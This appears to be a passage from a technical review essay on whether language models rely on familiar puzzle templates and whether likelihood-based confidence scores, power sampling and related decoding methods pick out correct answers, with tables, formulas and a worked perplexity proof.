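| GPT-5-nano | 0.986 | 0.942 | 0.279 | 0.084 |

Changing the story made almost no difference when everyone could see everyone else, so these models had evidently learned something more general than the text of the classic puzzles. Gabay and colleagues call this pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises the type of problem and applies its usual solution. They treat memorisation as the extreme case, in which the model has seen the exact problem before.

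The researchers interpret the sharp drop under limited views as a sign that the models depended on the familiar pattern. That may be right, but the puzzles with limited views are also much harder, as they acknowledge, so a model that reasoned from the rules might fail them too. The comparison between stories is easier to interpret because the logic stays the same. GPT-5 did far worse under limited views when the story was a classic, which suggests that the familiar story triggered the wrong solution. The familiar story helped GPT-5-nano, and the difference was smaller in the other two models.

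Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46% and 52% on the muddy children with full views, about what guessing yes or no would give. Gabay and colleagues left these models out of the main analysis. The prompt told models to answer first and explain afterwards, which probably put those that don't reason before answering at a serious disadvantage.

### Oversight, a guess about the user, or the template?

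A model that gives the old answer to a changed question may have missed the change, or detected it but treated it as the user's mistake. It may also have interpreted the changed condition correctly and still given the familiar solution.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish between missing a change to a problem and failing to act on it. They added unusual conditions to competition mathematics problems, then had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution reflected the new condition. They calculated accuracy for all solutions and for only those that passed this check. The table compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same family on problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

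| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reflects the new condition | 75.6% | 81.8% |
| Correct, all solutions | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Correct, if the solution reflects the condition | 59.1% | 49.2% |

Overlooking the new condition explains only part of the failures. These rates imply that roughly 70% of QwQ's wrong answers came from solutions that initially took it into account. Some of these may be ordinary mathematical errors, since the problems are hard. It is also uncertain whether the reasoning model is less accurate, because the margins of error are around seven percentage points.

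Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a model's solution with the standard solutions to the original and changed problems. Accuracy hardly fell when fewer than about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, but it fell steeply above that level. In reasoning models, the wrong solutions tended to drift further towards the original as they went on, so a model can start on the changed problem and end up solving the original.

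It is harder to dismiss the idea that models make a reasonable guess about what the user meant. People misquote riddles, and someone who leaves out the trick by accident may well want the usual answer. Jang and colleagues found reasoning in which the model explicitly treated a changed condition as a typo. The better results for puzzles in a new setting do not rule this out, because a puzzle with no famous original does not look like a misquotation. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that expecting a trick is rational if nearly every riddle in the training text has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick. The human results support this reply, because people usually took the same altered riddles literally.

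Some errors are hard to justify as guesses about what the user meant. In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, the prompt states outright that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another, a model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits into temporarily infertile ones, which restored the well-known puzzle about a growing rabbit population. GPT-5's difficulty with classic stories in which characters have limited views is also unlikely to come from mistaking the limits for an error, since those prompts set out in detail who can see whom.

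Dependence on the template therefore seems to be a real cause, alongside the other two. It also fits the Bayesian explanation of the cipher tests, where models gave a common answer when they were uncertain which answer fitted the input. After a small edit to a famous riddle, most of the evidence still points to the original, so a model has to give the few changed words a lot of weight to reach the right answer.

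### Extended reasoning and newer models

Reasoning before answering often helps, but not reliably. Malek and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 19.6% of the full set of 97 simplified puzzles, o1 59.8% and o3 74.2%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse on the simplified puzzles than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. They found that prompts asking for structured thinking raised accuracy but did not eliminate the gap between originals and variants.

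In several tests the effect has become small or disappeared. Changing the names and numbers in school problems made almost no difference to GPT-4o even in 2024, and retelling the standard muddy children puzzle with new stories did not affect the best models. On the 64 puzzles with easily checked answers, o3 scored slightly higher on the simplified versions than on the originals, but on the full set of 97 it scored about 13 percentage points lower on the simplified versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to the altered riddles, compared with more than a third for every other model. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also strong models from 2026, failed most of the altered riddles when they answered quickly.

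None of these puzzle studies includes a model from the second half of 2026. A newer study of visual puzzle games, *TuringSpace* (2026), suggests that long reasoning can still go wrong in a similar way. Open models that reasoned at length often assumed that a puzzle worked the way such puzzles usually do, although nothing on the screen indicated this. The models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of the attempts, almost always only after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. In some cases, a model reached the right answer in its reasoning but still submitted its first choice.

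## Is the likelier of several answers more often right?

Researchers chose rare ciphers and altered riddles because the familiar answer to them is wrong, but on ordinary questions a familiar answer is often right. A model also computes likelihood as it writes, so using it takes almost no extra compute and requires neither an answer key nor a second model. There is therefore a reasonable case for sampling several solutions and keeping the most likely one. Whether this method works depends on which answers are compared.

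### Comparing questions and comparing answers

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard question right once. Every answer to the easy question has a log-likelihood of −0.1 per token, and every answer to the hard question has −0.5. To test likelihood as a sign of correctness, pair each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones and count how often the right answer scores higher:

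| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | The right answer |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Neither |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Neither |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | The wrong answer |

If a tie counts as half a win, the right answer wins 90% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But likelihood is no help in picking the right answer to either question, because all ten answers to each question tie. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with an example that has the same proportions. If the wrong answers to each question scored slightly higher than the right ones, the most likely answer to both questions would be wrong, yet the right answer would still win 81% of all pairs.

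Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same question. If likelihood is high merely because the question is easy, it is high for all N answers and doesn't help to choose between them. A score that separates easy questions from hard ones can still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding which answers a person should check.

A confidence score can match the actual chances of being right and still not help choose among several answers to a question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets 95% of answers to easy questions right and 5% of answers to hard ones. If it gives every easy answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard answer 0.05, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to choose between answers to the same question because they all get the same score.

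### Confidence scores

Length-normalised likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. Entropy and self-certainty use the probabilities of every token it could have written. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens to a question *x*, with a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the formulas are:

length-normalised likelihood = (1/*n*) Σ over *i* of log P(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y* before *i*)

negative entropy = (1/*n*) Σ over *i* and *j* of *pᵢ*(*j*) log *pᵢ*(*j*)

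self-certainty = −(1/*nV*) Σ over *i* and *j* of log [*V* × *pᵢ*(*j*)]

Here *pᵢ*(*j*) is the probability of vocabulary token *j* at position *i*. Entropy has a minus sign in its usual definition, so leaving it out gives a score that rises with confidence. Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally probable, to the model's distribution. For a single position and a vocabulary of four tokens, the scores are:

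| Probabilities of the four tokens | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.940 | 0.430 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.168 | 2.075 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.708 | 2.415 |

The last two rows show that entropy and self-certainty can disagree about how certain the model is. In the last row, the model splits most of its probability between two tokens, so entropy is higher than in the third row. Self-certainty is also higher, because it depends mainly on how little probability the model gives the other tokens. Neither score depends on which token the model then writes, but log-likelihood does. If the model writes one of the 0.01 tokens in the third row, that token's log-likelihood is −4.6.

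*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) proposes self-certainty as a way to choose between answers and tests it with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A single sampled answer was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty out of 64 raised this to 56.7%, but a majority vote over the same 64 answers reached 63.4%.

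Combining self-certainty with voting helped slightly. Kang and colleagues ranked the *N* answers by self-certainty and gave the answer at rank *r* a vote of (*N* − *r* + 1)^*p*. With *p* = 0 this is a majority vote, and with a very large *p* only the top answer counts. The best setting they report for 64 answers, *p* = 1.2, reached 64.1%. Choosing the final answer with the highest average self-certainty reached only 32.9%, well below the accuracy of a single sample. An answer that appears only once can win this way if its score is high by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of samples grows.

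Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, had more success with scores for part of a solution. Their token confidence resembles self-certainty but covers only the *k* most probable tokens at each position:

token confidence = −(1/*k*) Σ over the top *k* tokens of log *pᵢ*(*j*)

One of their scores, tail confidence, averages this over the last 2,048 tokens. They sampled 512 solutions per problem, kept the 10% with the highest tail confidence and took a confidence-weighted vote among those. The table compares this with a plain majority vote and with weighting all 512 votes by average confidence. HMMT is a mathematics competition, like AIME.

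| Model and test | Majority vote | All votes, weighted | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting every vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 combinations of model and test. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence raised accuracy in 11 combinations, sometimes only slightly, and lowered it in three. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence in wrong answers. The headline figure of 99.9% on AIME 2025 is a gain of less than one problem out of 30, but DeepSeek-8B gained about four problems out of 30 on HMMT. The method ranks solutions to the same problem, so its gains can't come from telling easy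 problems from hard ones.

### Power sampling

Instead of choosing among finished solutions, one can make a model more likely to write its high-likelihood ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by raising the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

P_α(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*)^α / Σ over all texts *z* of P(*z* | *x*)^α

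With their usual setting of α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Low-temperature sampling, an older method, raises the probability of each next token to the power α separately, whereas power sampling does this to the probability of the complete text. Suppose one possible text begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three begin with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A and B by 0.4² and 0.6², so it starts with A only 31% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so it starts with A 57% of the time.

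No program can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a random position in the solution so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the likelihoods of the old and new versions. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing a solution once. They compared the results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, with those of models trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

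| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

These large gains required no information about which answers are right, and they are the best argument for using likelihood as a guide. However, most of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature, and power sampling adds another 3 to 8 points. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports smaller gains on newer models, where power sampling raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2.35 to 3.50 points over ordinary sampling. That left accuracy about 8 to 12 points below reinforcement learning, and power sampling did not recover the gains from reinforcement learning on AIME problems.

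Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical power samplers do not get close to the power distribution. In effect, they search for likely text and are largely insensitive to α. A direct test of best-of-N selection in the same paper gave modest results. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% with one low-temperature solution, 62.6% with the solution that had the highest total likelihood, and 67.2% with the one that had the highest length-normalised likelihood. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, neither selection rule changed any of the three models' accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

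Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This gave the instruction-trained Qwen model the best results of any method they tried, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. But the base model ended up giving overly short answers, because short texts have higher total likelihoods. The approximate samplers avoid this problem only because they don't fully match the power distribution.

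Too high a power can also favour a wrong answer, even if the model usually gives the right one. In the earlier example, the right answer has ten wordings (0.07 each) and the wrong answer has one (0.1), so the right answer is 7 times as likely. With α = 4, it is only 2.4 times as likely, and with α above about 6.5, the wrong answer becomes more likely. Karan and Du note that directly maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning.

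### When a search for likely text succeeds too well

Researchers knew of this problem long before power sampling. Beam search builds a text token by token while keeping a fixed number of the most probable beginnings, and keeping more of them brings it closer to the most probable text. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, summarise work from 2016 to 2022 which found that wider searches often made the output worse, including in machine translation, and that the resulting text tended to be repetitive and lack diversity. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used perplexity to choose among finished solutions. Selection stopped improving after about 16 samples and favoured responses without any answer, many of which repeated themselves or stopped early. A larger pool of samples is more likely to contain a right answer, but also a text that is probable for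 reasons other than being right.

### Likelihood and correctness at four levels

Zenn and Geiping measured when likelier answers are more often correct. They tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were post-trained, meaning trained further, for example on instructions or rewards. They used at most 500 prompts from each of six datasets: MATH500, GPQA, MMLU (exam questions), MedQA (medical questions), HumanEval (programming tasks) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things such as format.

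The models wrote answers with eight decoding methods, which are procedures for turning probabilities into text. These were low-temperature sampling, three methods that exclude improbable next tokens (top-*k*, top-*p* and ε-sampling), beam search, best-of-N selection by likelihood, and two power samplers. One of the power samplers came from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which reports running over ten times faster than Karan and Du's procedure. Zenn and Geiping then compared likelihood with correctness at four levels:

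| What varies | What stays fixed | Relation between likelihood and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Model, dataset, method and its settings | Mostly positive, strongest on MATH500 |
| The settings of a method | Model, dataset and method | Accuracy rises about as often as it falls |
| The method | Model and dataset | Inconsistent |
| The answer | Model, question, method and its settings | Centred on zero, except on MATH500 |

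Across questions, the correlation depended mainly on the dataset and on whether the model was post-trained, and hardly at all on the decoding method. It was almost always positive for post-trained models. Base models varied more, and on IFEval their likelier answers were more often wrong. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few instructions like IFEval's in training.

Their main measure makes the correlation look stronger than it is for individual answers. They sort the answers by likelihood into ten equal groups, then correlate the groups' average log-likelihoods with their accuracies. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation would be 1, although likelihood would barely help to judge a single answer. A rank correlation of the ungrouped answers gave the same pattern with less extreme values.

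The correlation across questions also tended to be higher where the model was more accurate (*r* = 0.66 for base models and *r* = 0.59 for post-trained ones, over all combinations of model, dataset and method). Likelihood is therefore least reliable on tasks the model does badly, where a good selector would be most valuable. Zenn and Geiping point out that this also matters for using likelihood as a reward.

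Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness separately for each prompt. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero on every dataset except MATH500, where the average was positive. They were higher for questions that the model answered correctly more often, but the ranges were wide and overlapped.

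Even if the correlation averages zero across questions, likelihood may favour right answers to some questions and familiar wrong answers to others. But with only 32 answers per question, chance alone would also make the correlation vary widely, particularly when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Sampling at a low temperature may also weaken the correlation, because it removes many of the unlikely answers. Someone who doesn't know which questions likelihood helps with gains nothing on average by choosing the likelier answer, except on mathematics like that in MATH500.

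Zenn and Geiping's voting results fit this. Weighting votes by probability often did worse than a plain majority vote on low-temperature samples, and there was no consistent difference on samples from a power sampler. They ran the post-trained Qwen3 models without extended reasoning in the main experiments and cut all answers off at 3,072 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

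### How strong is the signal within a question?

Other studies find a weak positive relation between likelihood and correctness among answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per question from nine instruction-trained models, on two mathematics datasets and two with a broader mix of questions. When a right and a wrong solution to the same question were paired, the right one had the higher length-normalised likelihood 59.0% of the time. Another score, for which the model rated its own solution as 0 or 1, was the best calibrated of the four they tested, but it ranked the right solution higher only 52.2% of the time.

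Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that weighting votes by likelihood slightly beat a majority vote. On average, ten weighted votes did as well as 14.6 unweighted ones. This seems to contradict Zenn and Geiping, but the two groups weighted votes differently. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave a solution with confidence *c* a weight proportional to e^(*c*/*T*) and chose *T* for each model using a tenth of the questions. A very large *T* makes the weights nearly equal, as in a majority vote, so a well-chosen *T* should rarely do much worse than that. Half of their datasets were also mathematical, the area where Zenn and Geiping found a positive correlation.

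Accuracy after voting can also understate how well a score ranks answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five solutions, four with the same wrong answer and one right. If the right solution has a score of 2 and each wrong one has 1, the score ranks them perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2. They therefore measured ranking directly, in five reasoning models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families on AIME and GPQA problems. They tested four certainty scores, including self-certainty and negative entropy. For every model, averaged over the tests, all four scores were better at identifying which questions the model would do well on than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at separating answers within a question. For both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma model, negative entropy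 was near chance or below it, while self-certainty did better. For the smaller Gemma model, every score separated right from wrong answers comparatively well.

The scores also depend on what kind of text a solution contains. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words. Later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first piece, presumably because the beginning of a word often determines the rest. A solution with more notation can therefore have a higher average, whether or not its mathematics is right. But leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers did not consistently improve the ranking.

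Zhou and colleagues also found that information about a question's difficulty appears early in a solution, while the weaker information about whether the answer is right is concentrated near the end. This may help explain why Fu and colleagues did well with tail confidence. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many solutions to sample for each question and late certainty to weight the votes. Their method averaged 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 solutions, and used 82.4% fewer tokens to generate the solutions. The reduction in tokens came from using early certainty, which only had to indicate how difficult the question was. Weighting the votes by late certainty raised accuracy on average, but how much it helped depended on the model.

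## Does a likelihood score notice broken reasoning?

Length normalisation averages the log-likelihood over all tokens, so a single wrong token has little effect on the score of a long solution. In a solution of 500 tokens, a wrong digit with probability 0.01 lowers the average by only about 0.009 compared with a token with probability 1. The other 499 tokens offset this if each is about 1% more probable, for example 0.908 instead of 0.9.

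Adding up the log-probabilities without dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, because differences in wording then add up as well. With the probabilities from the earlier example of familiar and unusual wording, ten unusual template tokens lower the total by as much as this wrong digit does.

Real errors may be even harder to detect. A model rarely writes a token that it gives a probability of 0.01, so many of its mistakes will be tokens with fairly high probabilities. A wrong digit with a probability of 0.3 lowers the average by only 0.0024. The steps after it may also be highly probable if they follow from it, as in "17 + 8 = 24, and 24 × 2 = 48".

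### Scoring part of a solution

One possible remedy is to score only the tokens that matter. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this on tasks with very long prompts. In one task, a model has to find a particular line in a text and report the number in it. Most of its answer is a set phrase that it can copy from the question. Across prompt lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

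Ordinary text doesn't come with its important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues look for tokens that are much easier to predict with the full text than with only the last few dozen tokens:

difference = log P(token | all preceding text) − log P(token | the last *K* tokens)

In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a log-probability difference above 2, meaning the full text made them more than seven times as probable. Perplexity on such tokens correlated at −0.96 with models' scores on a long-text benchmark, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them. Both correlations are across models, not across different answers to one question.

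Important tokens are harder to identify in a reasoning trace. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures of how well different reasoning strategies work. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of Fang and colleagues' measure. The solutions were short, which may explain why a correction designed for long texts didn't help. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages the probabilities of only the least probable tokens in each solution, but this produced nearly the same rankings as averaging over all tokens (a correlation of 0.983).

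Another option is to score a solution by its weakest passage. Fu and colleagues argue that a few confident tokens can mask many uncertain passages, so one of their scores uses the lowest average confidence in any window of 2,048 tokens. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a small reasoning model and found that it mostly measures length. Confidence rises and falls slowly over a solution, so a longer solution is likely to reach a lower point by chance. Confidence also changed more rapidly from token to token in wrong solutions. Length did not explain this difference, but it was too weak a signal to improve a vote.

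*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) moved a 64-token window along each solution and found that confidence was most informative about correctness near the end. Zhou and colleagues found the same. But confidence near the end may mostly reflect confidence in the final answer, in which case it would not show where the working went wrong.

### A proof that low perplexity allows mistakes

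In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues prove that averaging can hide an error almost completely. In their task, a model receives a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the string. After "01010|", for example, it should write "01010".

The proof builds on a theorem by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model must also use what Pasten and colleagues call compact positional encoding, which represents the tokens' positions with numbers that stay within fixed bounds however long the text is. This includes the widely used rotary method but excludes some others, such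 as those that adjust attention according to the length of the text.

The theorem says that a small enough change to a prompt has only a small effect on the next token. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two prompts *x* and *x*′ of equal length that end in the same token:

if *x* and *x*′ differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, then |P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x*′)| ≤ ε for every next token *y*

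Each layer of a transformer takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Under the theorem's assumptions, no token's weight can exceed a fixed multiple of another's, so the influence of any one token shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Early tokens have more influence on the tokens just after them, and most of the proof shows that this effect stays limited.

Veličković and colleagues apply the theorem to copying as follows:

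1. Suppose the model can copy the beginning of an endless string α, whatever the length *N* of that beginning, and always gives the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than ½. Choose ε smaller than ½ − γ.
2. Take *N* larger than 1/δ and flip one bit of α to get a new string, β. The two prompts now differ in less than a share δ of their tokens.
3. When the model has to copy β, its probabilities stay within ε of those for α, so every bit of α still has a probability above ½. A model that always writes the most probable bit therefore writes α, which is wrong in one place.
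4. Now calculate the average loss on the correct copy, β. The flipped bit has a low probability, but the proof assumes that the software never lets a probability fall below some small positive value. The loss on this bit is therefore limited, and dividing it by *N* makes it negligible in a long string. The other bits are almost as probable as they were for α.

For any small margin, the log-perplexity of β therefore falls below −ln(1 − γ) plus that margin once the string is long enough. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of β approaches zero as *N* grows, even though the model always copies β wrongly.

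For example, suppose a model copies 1,000 bits and gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99, except for a flipped last bit, which gets 0.01. The average loss on the correct copy is 0.0146, compared with 0.0101 for a string the model copies without error. The corresponding perplexities are 1.015 and 1.010. Dividing by *N* also shrinks the training signal from the wrong bit, so Veličković and colleagues conclude that ordinary training cannot teach the model both strings once they are long enough.

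The experiments used a small transformer trained only to copy and Gemma 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters. In both cases, α was a row of zeros and β was a row of zeros with a 1 at the end. As the rows got longer, each model's probabilities and perplexities for the two strings became more alike. The probability of copying β correctly fell sharply, while α mostly remained easy to continue. The results for Gemma were noisy because it sometimes miscounted the zeros and tried to end its answer early.

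### What the proof implies for choosing answers

The theorem concerns a model's average loss on true text, in this case the correct copy of β. It shows that someone could measure a loss close to zero and wrongly conclude that the model can copy the string. The theorem doesn't compare the likelihoods of two candidate answers.

In the example with 1,000 bits, the correct copy has an average log-likelihood of −0.0146 and the wrong copy −0.0101, so selection by likelihood picks the wrong one. The total log-likelihood gives the same order, so averaging doesn't cause the error. Looking at the wrong bit alone would not help either, because the model assigns it a probability of 99%. Averaging can hide a token with low probability, but a confident mistake contains no such token.

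The theorem also doesn't show how often such strings occur or how long they must be. In a trained model, attention can give one token far more weight than another, so a single changed token may matter even in a long prompt. Pasten and colleagues point out that their argument doesn't apply if the model writes out reasoning that gets longer as the input does.

Their experiments suggest that the effect can occur at practical lengths. They gave models 100 pairs of Python functions and asked whether each function would compile without syntax errors. The two functions in a pair differed in one token, such as "for" in place of an equals sign, which made one of them invalid. Llama 3 8B gave different answers for the two functions in only 21% of pairs, and Phi-4 gave the same answer in every pair. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models gave different answers more often. The models had to answer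 with a single token, and poor programming ability could also explain some of the failures.

### More accurate models with worse perplexity

Averaging over a long text isn't the only problem that Veličković and colleagues identify. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right in a share *a* of cases and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is:

−*a* ln(1 − γ) − (1 − *a*) ln γ

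A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has an average log loss of 0.500, which is better than the 0.604 of a model that is right 85% of the time with 98% confidence. The penalty for a confident mistake is so large that the second model would have to be right about 87.7% of the time, at the same confidence, to match the first. An accurate but underconfident model can also improve its perplexity by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy falls.

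Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a model they trained to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity were usually more accurate (a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities, which made perplexity a misleading guide to the best copy.

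### Removing the links between steps

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, study the use of likelihood and other confidence scores to choose among candidate solutions. They ask whether the scores depend on how each step follows from earlier ones, or only on how plausible each step looks on its own.

Researchers sampled ten solutions per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions from GPQA), LogiQA (logic questions) and AR-LSAT (reasoning puzzles from a law school entrance test). They then disrupted the solutions or the scoring in several ways and checked how often the top-scoring solution still had the right answer.

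In the first test, Kim and Kim hid earlier steps while scoring each step. In the second, they hid the question too. For likelihood, the three versions are:

ordinary score = average of log P(token | question, earlier steps, this step so far)

steps hidden = average of log P(token | question, this step so far)

steps and question hidden = average of log P(token | this step so far)

They also had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, score the complete solutions. In a further test, they shuffled the steps before scoring. The table gives the percentage of right answers when solutions were chosen by self-certainty. The first three columns are averages over the five question sets.

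| Scoring method | Qwen | Llama | Phi | Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 | 32.0 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 46.2 |
| Steps hidden | 50.0 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 45.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps and question hidden | 49.4 | 28.4 | 32.1 | 42.9 | 36.4 |
| Much smaller scorer | 46.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Steps shuffled | 50.1 | 30.1 | 34.6 | 44.4 | 41.4 |

Hiding the earlier steps lowered the averages by at most 2.3 points. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly measure how fluent and common the text is, and are largely insensitive to its logical structure.

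Some scores changed more than the averages. When the steps were hidden, Qwen's score fell by 6.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or 13 questions, and by 5.2 points on LogiQA, and Llama's fell by 6.8 points on MATH500. But all three models improved on AR-LSAT, which partly offset the losses elsewhere. Those improvements probably mean little, because AR-LSAT questions have five options and the models' ordinary scores, between 15.7% and 22.6%, were close to the 20% expected from guessing.

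Averaging over different confidence scores also hides changes. Kim and Kim report that shuffling the steps changed Llama's accuracy, averaged over self-certainty, likelihood and entropy, only from 29.05% to 29.01%. But accuracy fell from 32.0% to 30.1% with self-certainty and rose from 24.5% to 26.5% with likelihood. A score that selects badly can easily improve when disrupted, and on MATH500 likelihood had picked a correct answer for only 21.0% of problems, less than half the rate of self-certainty. Shuffling raised likelihood's rate to 29.2%.

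Kim and Kim tried the other two disruptions only on Qwen's solutions to MATH500. Having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points (one problem out of 500) when solutions were selected by self-certainty or likelihood, and did not lower it when they were selected by entropy. Cutting off the end of each solution also made little difference. Scores based on the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens did about as well as scores based on the whole solution, and for likelihood and entropy, including more text slightly lowered accuracy. But the paper gives the cut-off lengths in tokens in one place and in characters in another. The average solution is about 22,000 characters long, so 5,000 characters would be less than a quarter of it, but 5,000 tokens could be most of it.

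Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Phi scores about 33% on GSM8K in the main tables but between 81% and 86% in one of the fuller tables, which is much more plausible for these school problems. The largest loss in the main tables is Qwen's fall from 52.0% to 32.8% with the smaller scorer, but the fuller results show a much smaller drop. The size of any single change is therefore uncertain.

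### Does stable accuracy show that the scores ignore logic?

Even if all the figures were right, stable accuracy would be weak evidence that the scores don't depend on logic. Qwen's selected answers on MATH500 were right 95.6% of the time, so most problems probably had few wrong candidates, and selecting by a poor score would have worked almost as well as selecting by a good one. Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing and truncation only in this setting.

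Accuracy can also stay stable because the score never helped. Ruling this out requires knowing how often a randomly chosen candidate is right, which Kim and Kim report only for Phi on GPQA-Diamond (23.9%). Selection by undisturbed self-certainty reached 21.7% there, slightly worse than random, so the disruptions had no benefit to remove.

The losses are also hard to interpret without such a baseline. If random choice gave Qwen 45% on GPQA-Diamond, hiding the steps would have removed nearly all the benefit of selection, which would suggest that the score depends heavily on earlier steps. If random choice gave 30%, about 70% of the benefit would have remained, which would suggest that the score mostly doesn't depend on them. Selection may often have brought little benefit in the first place, since likelihood is only weakly related to correctness among answers to the same question.

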